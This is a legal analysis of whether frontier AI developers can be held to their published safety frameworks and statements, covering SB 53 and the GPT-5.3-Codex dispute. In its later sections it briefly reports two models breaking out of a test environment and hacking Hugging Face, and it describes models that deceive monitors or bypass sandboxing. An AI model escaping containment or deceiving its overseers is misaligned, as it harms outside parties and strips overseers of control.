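# Whether AI developers can be held to what they say about their own safety practices

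## What AI developers say about safety, and when the law holds a speaker to it

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, usually called frontier AI, publish a good deal about safety. They describe how they test a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, how they guard it against theft, and what they would do if it proved too dangerous to release. Outsiders can check little of this, so legislators, customers and investors have to rely partly on what the companies write. In the United States, a developer might have to answer for such a statement under new state laws on frontier AI, under consumer-protection or securities law, or under the rules against false statements to governments. None of these covers everything a developer says, and a statement outside all of them may have no legal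 effect.

### Where the statements appear

The main document is the safety framework, in which a developer sets out how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a comparison since updated by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with frameworks as of December 2025. Most frameworks set thresholds, which are abilities that would make a model dangerous. The developer tests for these abilities and commits to adding safeguards when a model reaches a threshold. Nine of the twelve frameworks also contain conditions for halting a model's release, and eight contain conditions for halting its development.

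Other documents cover particular models. Anthropic publishes a system card (some developers call it a model card) with each new model family, reporting test results and known limitations. Every three to six months it also publishes a risk report, which gives its reasons for continuing to develop and deploy its models despite the risks. Anthropic also has two frameworks. It calls the first, the Responsible Scaling Policy, voluntary, and uses the second to comply with regulation, including SB 53, a California law that has required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it since January 2026.

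Developers also made pledges to governments at the White House in 2023, at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and again in September 2026. That month, six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" after meeting President Trump, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Executives also give interviews and press briefings, and a company that plans to sell shares to the public must describe its risks to investors.

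### Descriptions, promises and opinions

The kind of statement a developer makes matters more than where it appears. Anthropic writes on its Transparency Hub, a web page about its safety practices, that its models are protected by "two-party controls", a check on each user's access and multifactor authentication. Two-party controls prevent any one person from acting alone. Because the statement describes present practice, someone with access to the company's systems could check whether it was accurate when published.

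In its framework, Meta promises that if a model reaches the company's critical risk threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the danger, "we will stop development", as quoted by METR. When Meta published that sentence, the only fact it could misstate was Meta's own intention. US courts accordingly tend to treat a promise as false only if the speaker did not mean to keep it when making it, and a later change of mind does not prove that. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index, a scorecard from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, judged in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

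Duball recorded two opinions about risk after the September 2026 meeting. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke of "very real risks" from AI, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the chipmaker, saw "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". Nobody can prove either opinion wrong the way they could a claim about access controls. A plaintiff would have to show that the speaker did not believe what he said, or that his words implied a fact that was untrue.

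Developers' statements about safety often combine a description of practice, a promise and an opinion. OpenAI writes in its framework that it does not deploy models above its "High" capability threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. The present tense makes this read as a description of practice, but anyone thinking about the next model will take it as a promise, and whether the risks are small enough is a matter of OpenAI's opinion. A litigant would have to separate these elements before arguing that any of them was false.

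### Why a public promise usually binds nobody

A company can publicly promise to stop developing a dangerous model and still owe nothing to anyone, because a contract requires an exchange and people who read the promise on a web page give nothing in return. A paying customer does have a contract with the developer, but its terms are set by the service agreement, which usually doesn't include a safety framework published elsewhere on the site.

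US courts sometimes enforce a promise even though the speaker received nothing in exchange, under a doctrine called promissory estoppel. The speaker must have had reason to expect that someone would act on the promise, that person must have done so, and enforcement must be needed to prevent injustice. The doctrine suits a worker who moves across the country for a job that the employer then withdraws. Members of the public would have a weak claim over Meta's sentence about stopping development, since hardly anyone has acted in reliance on it. An engineer who turned down other offers because of that sentence would have a stronger claim, but she would still have to show what she lost when the promise was broken.

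Governments that receive a pledge are not necessarily better placed to enforce it. Trump called the September 2026 commitments "morally binding", but Duball noted that the White House had announced no mechanism to enforce them. On December 4, 2026, King Charles presented principles for AI drawn up with Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others. The foundation that helped arrange the talks said the principles were not meant to prescribe a regulatory system, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026).

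A legislature can fill these gaps by requiring publication, giving an official the right to sue, and removing the need to prove that anyone relied on the statement. Without such a statute, the main pressure on a developer to keep its word is reputation, and some evidence exists on how well that works.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulation on the same matters came into force.

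Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the commitments. They searched for evidence only in what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, excluding leaks, press reports and outside analysis. A company earned one point for an indicator if its documents showed that it had done what the excerpt described, and zero otherwise. Two of the researchers independently scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

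The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%. The averages for the eight commitments were as follows.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Sharing information on risks | 53% |
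| Red-teaming (attacking one's own models to find weaknesses) | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 23% |

The highest average overstates how well the companies did. Half of the sixteen made no models that produce audio or images, and most of these got full scores for marking output that they did not produce. Among the eight that did make such models, the average was 84%, still the best result for any commitment. The lowest average was for securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy in order to run it. Wang and colleagues give this average as 17% in their abstract and 23% in their results, and it is the lowest on either figure. The two figures differ because Palantir is listed among eleven companies with a score of zero but has full marks in the score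 table.

The study's scores measure what the public can verify, which is probably less than what the companies did. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required the companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reason not to describe its defenses against theft. A zero therefore does not show that a company broke its word. In a lawsuit, the plaintiff would normally have to prove a breach, and a company's silence would be very weak evidence of one.

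The wording of the commitments also makes them hard to enforce. One commitment includes "protecting children". Wang and colleagues gave Meta that point for its work with two child-safety organizations, even though Meta encrypts messages end to end, so nobody can scan them for signs of child sexual exploitation. They gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did things that worked against the goal, because the text set no standard for deciding what was enough, and a judge would have found none in it either.

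Some companies later published accounts of how they had met the commitments, and the researchers disputed several of these accounts. Salesforce, for example, cited its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws, but did not specify that the program covered its AI systems. Such reports deserve more legal attention than the original pledges because a company that writes "we have done what we promised" is making a factual claim, which can be false in a way that a promise seldom is.

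### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. The signatories agreed to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. According to AGORA's archived copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they also agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The commitments allow a company's approach to "evolve" if the company explains the change publicly.

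Whether a signatory has published a safety framework is the easy part to check. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that eight of the twenty signatories had not, including all three Chinese ones. METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

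Much less is known about whether the other twelve follow what they published, which "often remains unclear" according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), a paper that argues for outside checks. Part of the reason is how the frameworks are written. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. The criteria are demanding for a young field, and they measure documents, not conduct. The paper's observation about wording is the part relevant to the law. Most of the companies write "may consider" or "as appropriate" about steps as serious as a pause in development, and they define thresholds with words like "severe" that nobody can measure.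 As a result, even an outsider who knew everything a company did often could not tell whether it had kept its commitment.

Legislators have nonetheless built on these documents. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank study of nine approaches to governing frontier AI, places the Seoul commitments among the lightest-touch approaches, but finds that state laws also use published safety frameworks. Once a statute applies, the dispute is about what it requires rather than whether a promise is binding.

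### Six questions for any legal claim

Whether a developer can be held legally responsible for a statement depends on what the relevant law counts as a statement, what makes it false, whether it is material, what state of mind the speaker must have had, who can sue, and what the remedy is. Suppose, for example, that a developer writes on its website that no employee acting alone can copy a model's weights, when in fact twenty engineers can each do so.

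Some laws cover anything a company says to sell a product. Others cover only what it files with an agency or says about a listed kind of risk, so the invented sentence may fall under one law and not another. Courts also disregard puffery, which is praise too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. Anthropic's Transparency Hub refers to a "comprehensive cybersecurity program", a phrase that might well count as puffery. The invented sentence is specific enough to check, so it would not.

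It is also plainly false. But suppose the developer had written that two people must approve every request to copy the weights, and had left out that the twenty engineers can copy them without making a request. That would be a half-truth, literally accurate but misleading because of what it omits. Many laws on deception treat a half-truth like a falsehood, whereas complete silence is often lawful unless a statute requires disclosure.

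A false statement is material if it would matter to the decision of the person the law protects. An investor may care very much that one dishonest engineer could steal the company's main asset, but a student who uses the chatbot for homework probably does not. The same false statement about that risk could therefore be material in a securities case and immaterial in a consumer case.

The employee who wrote the web page may not have known about the twenty engineers. The developer is still liable under a law with no state of mind requirement. Some other laws require that the speaker was careless. Others require that it knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth, which US securities law calls scienter. Under either kind of law, the case may depend on internal messages that the plaintiff has not yet seen.

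A statute may let only an official, such as a state attorney general, sue over a breach. If it also lets individuals sue, it gives them a private right of action. Without that right, a person harmed by the false statement can complain to the attorney general, who does not have to act.

An official who wins often obtains a civil penalty, which is money that a court orders the violator to pay the government without a criminal conviction. Private plaintiffs usually seek damages for their losses. A court may also order the developer to stop misleading people, and some orders also require better security. If an order does not require better security, the developer can comply by deleting the misleading sentence and leaving the twenty engineers' access unchanged.

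## The duty to publish a safety framework and follow it

California's SB 53 removes most of the obstacles to enforcing a public promise in court, but only for promises in a developer's safety framework. If a large developer breaks its framework, the state can sue without proving that the company never meant to follow it, that anyone relied on it, or that anyone lost money.

### Which developers the law covers

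The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes fine-tuning after the first training run, so a company cannot stay below the threshold by training one model in stages. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

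SB 53 requires only large frontier developers to publish a framework. A startup that trains a model above the compute threshold but earns less than the revenue threshold still has to publish basic facts about the model, report critical safety incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty section applies only to large developers, so SB 53 sets no fine for a startup that neglects these duties.

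Both thresholds may quickly become outdated. California's Department of Technology must advise the Legislature by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, on whether to update them.

### The ten matters a framework must describe

A framework must address catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

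The developer must describe how it approaches each of the following:

1. building national standards, international standards and industry best practice into the framework
2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assessing whether a model has reached them
3. applying safeguards according to the results
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company
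5. using outsiders to assess the risks and the safeguards
6. revisiting and updating the framework
7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft and tampering
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. making sure, through internal governance, that its staff carry out these processes
10. managing catastrophic risk from its own internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

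The Legislature chose the topics a framework must cover and let companies decide what to say about them. A developer has to explain its capability thresholds, for example, but it may set them as high as it likes. It also has to describe its approach to outside assessment, and a court might well accept "we use outside assessors where appropriate." *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Ziosi et al., 2026), lists the level of detail among the choices California faces in implementing the law. The report describes the law's basic bargain as companies designing their own risk management, because they hold much of the expertise, while public bodies check their claims.

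### How a company's own text becomes law

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. Under the penalty section, it can be fined for failure "to comply with its own frontier AI framework". Together, these clauses make the framework legally binding, even though the developer writes it and no official approves it.

Suppose one developer writes that an outside laboratory will test every new model for two weeks before release, while a competitor writes that it may consult outside testers as appropriate. Both then release a model after three days of internal testing. Only the first has broken the law, although both did the same thing and exposed the public to the same risk. Loose phrases like the second developer's, which Stelling and colleagues found in most frameworks, now also protect a company from penalties. Tyler Johnston,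 founder of the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, has described the law's minimum as little more than adopting a safety plan of one's choice and being honest about it.

SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its safety framework, whatever the developer's state of mind. The law excuses a false statement that was reasonable and made in good faith, but this exception does not cover a failure to comply with the framework. A developer that leaves out a safeguard because it sincerely misread its framework has still failed to comply. Its sincerity could at most persuade a judge to treat the violation as less severe and set a lower penalty.

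The developer must review the framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version within 30 days, along with a justification that no official has to approve.

### The report at each release

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Every developer's report must include its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took to fulfill its framework for that model. It can put all this in a system card instead of a separate report.

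The summary of steps taken under the framework is probably the most useful part for enforcement. At every release the developer has to describe how it applied its own rules, and anyone can check that description against the framework.

SB 53 limits what the comparison can reveal. It defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, so a company need not publish a report on a model that only its own staff use. Developers may also remove information from the documents they publish, for instance to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. The Attorney General could therefore seek the full text in a lawsuit well after the release.

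### Penalties and who can seek them

A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or does not follow its framework. The amount depends on the severity of the violation. The Legislature lowered the maximum from $10 million in an earlier draft of the bill.

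The Legislature did not define a single violation. If a developer's framework requires a safeguard and the developer runs a model without it for 100 days, a judge could count one violation or a hundred. The judge would have a similar choice if the developer skipped the same test for five models. Until a court decides how to count violations, nobody can say whether the largest realistic penalty is $1 million or many times that.

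A single penalty, capped at $1 million, would be small for the companies concerned. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article on the Midas Project's findings, argues that the cap does little to deter a company like Anthropic, whose revenue was approaching $20 billion a year. At that rate, $1 million is about 26 minutes of revenue. Even for the smallest company that the framework duty covers, $1 million is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. A public finding that a developer broke its own safety rules might cost it more than the fine, through lost customers or later lawsuits, but that would depend on how much weight customers and courts gave the finding.

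Only the Attorney General can bring a case under SB 53's penalty section, which does not mention court orders. An Attorney General who wanted a judge to make a developer install a missing safeguard would have to rely on another law, and SB 53 preserves the remedies that other laws provide.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have adopted the same model. New York overhauled its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2026 to bring it close to California's law, and the governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the three laws' core requirements as substantially the same.

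| State and law | Who must have a framework | Maximum civil penalty | Who can sue | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | $1 million per violation | Attorney General only | January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | The same | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Attorney general | January 1, 2027 |
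| Illinois, SB 315 | The same | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Attorney general | January 1, 2027; framework duty from January 1, 2028 |

Even the higher cap for repeated violations is small compared with the revenue of the leading developers. Three officials will be able to act independently, which may matter more than the cap. A developer that offers the same model under the same framework nationwide could break three laws with one omission, and an attorney general in New York or Illinois could sue even if California's did not. Illinois will also require a yearly outside audit, which California and New York do not.

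### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

Less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating it. The accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs software, which OpenAI released in February 2026. Much of the dispute depended on the layout of a table in a company document (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

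OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes a table that lists the threshold, the risk, and the required safeguards for each kind of dangerous capability. A model reaches the "High" threshold in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyberattacks, for instance by automating entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The framework then requires security controls, safeguards against misuse before external deployment, and "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment. A misaligned model works against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving the people who monitor it, and could do damage inside the company before any customer has used it.

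GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. But the model had passed all three tests that OpenAI used as warning signs, and OpenAI could not rule the capability out. The card's introduction describes the launch as "activating the associated safeguards".

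The card covers safeguards against misuse at length and misalignment much more briefly. OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex for five months, but only after the fact, so the monitoring could not stop a model in the middle of a harmful action. The company acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment, in which its framework requires it to present evidence that its safeguards are sufficient. The Midas Project concluded that OpenAI's framework required misalignment safeguards and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

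OpenAI had already defended itself in a note in the system card. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and wrote that the wording could suggest that any model with High cyber capability needed these safeguards for internal deployment. The company said it had meant that they were necessary only when the capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53.

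### Which reading fits the text better

The words "in conjunction with" appear in the risk column of the Preparedness Framework's cybersecurity row. OpenAI warns there that a model with long-range autonomy and the ability to bypass sandboxing or monitoring might compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk. The safeguards column does not mention autonomy.

OpenAI's reading has some logic. The last column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", so each safeguard should address a risk in the column beside it. In that row, the only risk in which a model threatens OpenAI's own controls involves long-range autonomy. If the model lacks that autonomy, it is fair to ask what risk the misalignment safeguards would address.

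Other parts of the document count against OpenAI's reading. Entries in the safeguards column include conditions such as "for external deployment" and "for large-scale internal deployment", so OpenAI knew how to limit a safeguard and did not limit this one to autonomous models. A separate table covers long-range autonomy and calls for a safeguards report on misalignment if a model has that ability and is also High in any tracked category. On OpenAI's reading, the cybersecurity entry mostly repeats that rule, and courts generally avoid interpretations that make a provision redundant. OpenAI could answer that the separate table lists only a "potential response", whereas the cybersecurity entry makes the safeguards mandatory.

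Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher reports that two other commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, agreed. All three were writing after the dispute had begun. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, examined the text when it was new, and his reading somewhat helps OpenAI's case. He thought that High cyber capability "probably" triggered misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, but wrote that long-range autonomy might be the crucial trigger and that the document was unclear on the point. He was a severe critic of OpenAI, so he had no reason to invent an ambiguity that would excuse it.

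On balance, the Midas Project's reading is better. OpenAI plausibly explains why the safeguard exists, but to make autonomy a condition of the duty, it has to take words from one column and apply them to another. Still, a careful outsider found the text confusing ten months before anyone had a stake in how it was read.

### Whether the model was autonomous

Even if a court accepted OpenAI's reading, it would still have to ask whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it lacked robust evaluations for this ability and used tests of related skills as proxies. Its spokesperson added that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result.

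The evidence in the card is mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for the previous Codex model, and OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. But Irregular, a security company that tested the model for OpenAI, found that it solved none of the challenges in a benchmark of multi-stage attacks under realistic constraints. The framework's definition is also demanding, because it requires the model to be able to complete enough steps to carry out a serious threat, such as a cyberattack, without a person directing it.

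OpenAI could not rule out that the model had High cyber capability, so it assumed that it did. It also had no robust way to rule out long-range autonomy, but it proceeded on the basis that the model lacked it. The Midas Project objected that OpenAI could not definitively prove this, particularly since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led benchmarks of autonomous work.

The objection matters because the framework lists a model's lack of autonomous capability as one possible argument in a Safeguards Report on misalignment. Even on the Midas Project's reading, then, OpenAI might have satisfied its framework by showing, with good enough evidence, that GPT-5.3-Codex could not act autonomously. On OpenAI's own reading, it could skip the safeguards as long as it had not found autonomy, even if its tests were weak.

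### Who decides what a framework means

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has the final say when it is unclear whether the Preparedness Framework covers a model. It also recommends safeguards, which the company's leadership can accept or reject. These rules are for OpenAI's staff, and nothing in SB 53 requires a court to defer to a developer's interpretation of its own framework.

The law does not let a regulator decide what a framework requires either. California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments, but it has no such power. The first outsider whose interpretation has legal consequences is the Attorney General, who decides whether to sue, and the next is a judge. Gallagher points out that no independent body can resolve a dispute over a framework's meaning before a model goes on sale. By the time a court ruled, the developer might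 have replaced the model several times.

The Attorney General would also have to prove facts that the public argument took for granted, including that OpenAI's internal use of GPT-5.3-Codex was "large-scale" and that the Preparedness Framework was the document OpenAI had adopted to comply with SB 53. OpenAI did not contest the second point in the reply that Nolan reported, and if the Preparedness Framework was not that document, OpenAI needed to have published another, because the duty had applied since January 1. However, the Preparedness Framework does not match SB 53 exactly, since it is concerned with harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, far above the level at which SB 53 begins to treat a risk as catastrophic.

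### How a court might read an ambiguous framework

SB 53 contains no rule for interpreting an unclear framework, so a judge would have to borrow from other areas of law, most obviously contract law. In contract cases, courts ask what a reasonable reader would take the words to mean and give little weight to an intention that the writer kept private. If every other method fails to settle the meaning, California courts can read the words against the party that wrote them, because that party could have prevented the uncertainty. The Midas Project similarly argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rules before releasing the model. But a judge might hesitate to read a framework against its developer, because that rule is designed to protect the other party to a contract, and a framework has no other party.

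OpenAI could respond that this is a case about penalties. US courts tend to read penal provisions narrowly, and the Constitution requires fair notice of what the law forbids before the government punishes someone. That argument usually helps people who have to guess what a state-written rule means. It is less convincing from a company that wrote the rule itself and could have amended it at any time.

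The Legislature instructed courts to construe SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, one of which is to give the government and the public timely and accurate information. Readers would learn little from a framework if it meant whatever the company later said it meant, so the instruction supports reading frameworks according to the ordinary meaning of their words. But the instruction applies to the statute, and a judge would have to decide whether it also applies to the documents that companies write under it.

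Internal records might settle the question more easily than any rule of interpretation. OpenAI wrote in February that it had "recently realized" that the wording was ambiguous. The Attorney General could ask who realized this and when, and what the staff had believed until then. If teams had been planning misalignment safeguards for the first model to reach High in cybersecurity, OpenAI would struggle to maintain that it had never meant to require them. Messages from 2025 that mentioned autonomy as a condition would greatly help the company.

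OpenAI presented the note in the system card as an explanation of what the framework had always meant, and promised to make that meaning more explicit in future versions. If a judge decided that the note changed the rule, OpenAI would have had to publish a modified framework and a justification within 30 days. A developer has little need to amend its framework if it can explain away a requirement on the day it releases a model.

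Reading unclear terms against developers would also have a drawback, because a company that expected it could promise less instead of writing more precisely, and SB 53 does not require it to promise much.

### What became of the allegation

The Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing state law, including the new AI laws, and that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. The Midas Project had no right to sue. Nolan (2026) returned to the dispute in late July in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* and reported no enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex.

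In the meantime, OpenAI had changed which document serves as its framework under SB 53. On May 28, 2026, it published the *Frontier Governance Framework* and designated it for that purpose. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. The new document has no equivalent of the disputed entry on misalignment safeguards. It commits OpenAI to "appropriate" mitigations, so a watchdog would have much less to compare with a system card.

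The dispute revived in July, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an internal test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models had reportedly worked on their own for days. Johnston told Nolan that at least one of them clearly had long-range autonomy, so OpenAI could no longer use its February defense, and he asked where the safeguards were. By then, those safeguards appeared only in the Preparedness Framework, which Nolan described as a voluntary commitment. In August, OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

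The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that the hack did not trigger SB 53's disclosure or enforcement rules. In August, OpenAI asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex remains unresolved. A new framework does not cancel a violation of the old one, and the Attorney General could still ask a court to judge the February release by the framework in force at the time.

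## The ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk

A developer accused of breaking its safety framework will usually deny it, as OpenAI did over GPT-5.3-Codex. SB 53 regulates both the breach and the denial, because it also prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with a framework.

### The risk ban and the compliance ban

Section 22757.12(e) of California's Business and Professions Code contains two prohibitions. Paragraph (A), the risk ban, prohibits any frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading" statement about the catastrophic risk its models pose or how it manages that risk. Paragraph (B), the compliance ban, prohibits a large frontier developer from making such a statement about implementing or complying with its framework.

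The compliance ban will probably be easier to enforce than the ban on statements about catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer announces that its new model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon. To prove that false, the Attorney General would need experts to testify about what the model can do, and the developer would call experts of its own. If the developer instead announces that it ran every test in its framework, the Attorney General can compare the framework with the test records.

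The risk ban is also limited by SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. A false statement about a chatbot's effect on teenagers' mental health falls outside it, however serious the harm. A developer that falsely claimed to test for biological risks might argue that its model posed no foreseeable risk of that kind, so the claim was not about catastrophic risk. A court would probably reject this argument, because the ban would then depend on the assessment the developer had skipped. The compliance ban avoids this problem because a framework applies before anyone knows whether a particular model is dangerous.

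### Interviews, blog posts and silence

Neither ban is limited to the documents that SB 53 requires. The next subdivision, on redactions, refers to documents that a developer publishes "to comply with this section", but the bans don't include that phrase. On an ordinary reading, then, they also cover interviews and blog posts. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an online summary, worried that companies would respond by avoiding the subject.

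It is less clear who speaks for a company. A chief executive who discusses her company's models in an interview almost certainly does, but a researcher posting on a personal account probably does not, unless the company asked for or approved the post. SB 53 has no rule on this, so a court would apply the general law on when employees act for their employer.

The word "misleading" extends the ban to half-truths. Suppose a developer writes that outside experts tested a model for biological risks, but omits that the experts complained they had too little time to reach a conclusion. The statement is accurate, but most readers would take it to mean that the experts had found the model acceptable.

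Complete silence does not violate either ban, because the developer has made no statement. But a large developer must summarize its risk assessments and their results when it releases a model. If it left out the worst result, the summary could be misleading and might not count as the document that SB 53 requires. Legislators can also punish omissions directly. The Illinois General Assembly has considered a separate AI bill, SB 3444, that makes it a violation "to omit a material fact" in certain certifications to the state's attorney general.

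### Material to whom

Securities law protects investors and consumer law protects customers, but the Legislature did not specify whose judgment a false statement must affect under SB 53. It wrote the law to inform the government and the public. On that basis, a false statement would be material if it could change how an official or an attentive member of the public judged the danger from a model or the developer's handling of it.

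This standard would cover some falsehoods that customers and investors don't care about. For example, few customers ask whether a developer assesses models that it never releases, and some investors might be glad if it spent less on those assessments. But an official deciding whether to investigate the developer would want to know whether it does them.

Small errors would still be immaterial. If a developer reports 400 test runs when it carried out 390, hardly anyone would think differently of the model. But the error might be material if the ten missing runs were the only tests on nerve agents.

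A developer could argue for a stricter standard, under which a falsehood is material only if it hides a catastrophic risk. That would be hard to reconcile with the compliance ban, which concerns only whether a company followed its own procedures. A company can skip an important procedure without making a catastrophe more likely, for instance because the model turns out to be harmless.

### The good-faith exception

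The bans exempt a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was "reasonable under the circumstances". This exception was a late addition, absent from the ban described in the July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025). The analysis also sets out amendments that extended the ban to statements about compliance and created three tiers of penalties. The lowest tier was for unknowing violations that endangered nobody, which a developer would have had 30 days to correct. The highest was for knowing violations that endangered people.

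By September, amendments had removed those tiers and added the exception. In its analysis that month, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the exception among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". Business groups also asked for at least 60 days to correct any violation, but the Legislature did not grant this. A developer that quickly corrects a false statement can therefore ask for a lower penalty but has no right to avoid one.

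A statement must be both honest and reasonable to qualify. Suppose a spokesperson believes a colleague who tells her that the company completed all its tests, and she repeats the claim without checking the log, which shows otherwise. She spoke in good faith, but probably not reasonably. Or suppose an executive has favorable test results and calls a model safe, but privately believes it is dangerous. If the model turns out to be dangerous, his statement doesn't qualify despite the test results, because he did not make it in good faith.

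SB 53 therefore punishes careless falsehoods as well as lies, and the Attorney General does not have to prove that anyone knew a statement was false. The ban is stricter than a law with a scienter requirement, which careless speakers do not violate, but more lenient than SB 53's requirement that developers follow their frameworks. A developer that breaks its framework by mistake and then reasonably reports that it complied could pay a penalty for the breach but not for the report.

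The exception depends on the circumstances when the developer made the statement, so later discoveries do not count against the developer. This matters for AI because users sometimes find abilities in a model that careful testing missed. A developer that reported its tests accurately and drew a sensible conclusion should still be protected even if the conclusion proves badly wrong.

The ban is harder to apply when the people who write a statement don't know what their colleagues know. A press officer may honestly say that a safeguard is in use after engineers have switched it off. Courts disagree about when to combine the knowledge of different employees, so the company might be able to claim good faith. But it would struggle to show that publishing the claim was reasonable if nobody had asked the engineers who ran the safeguard.

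### Who has to prove good faith

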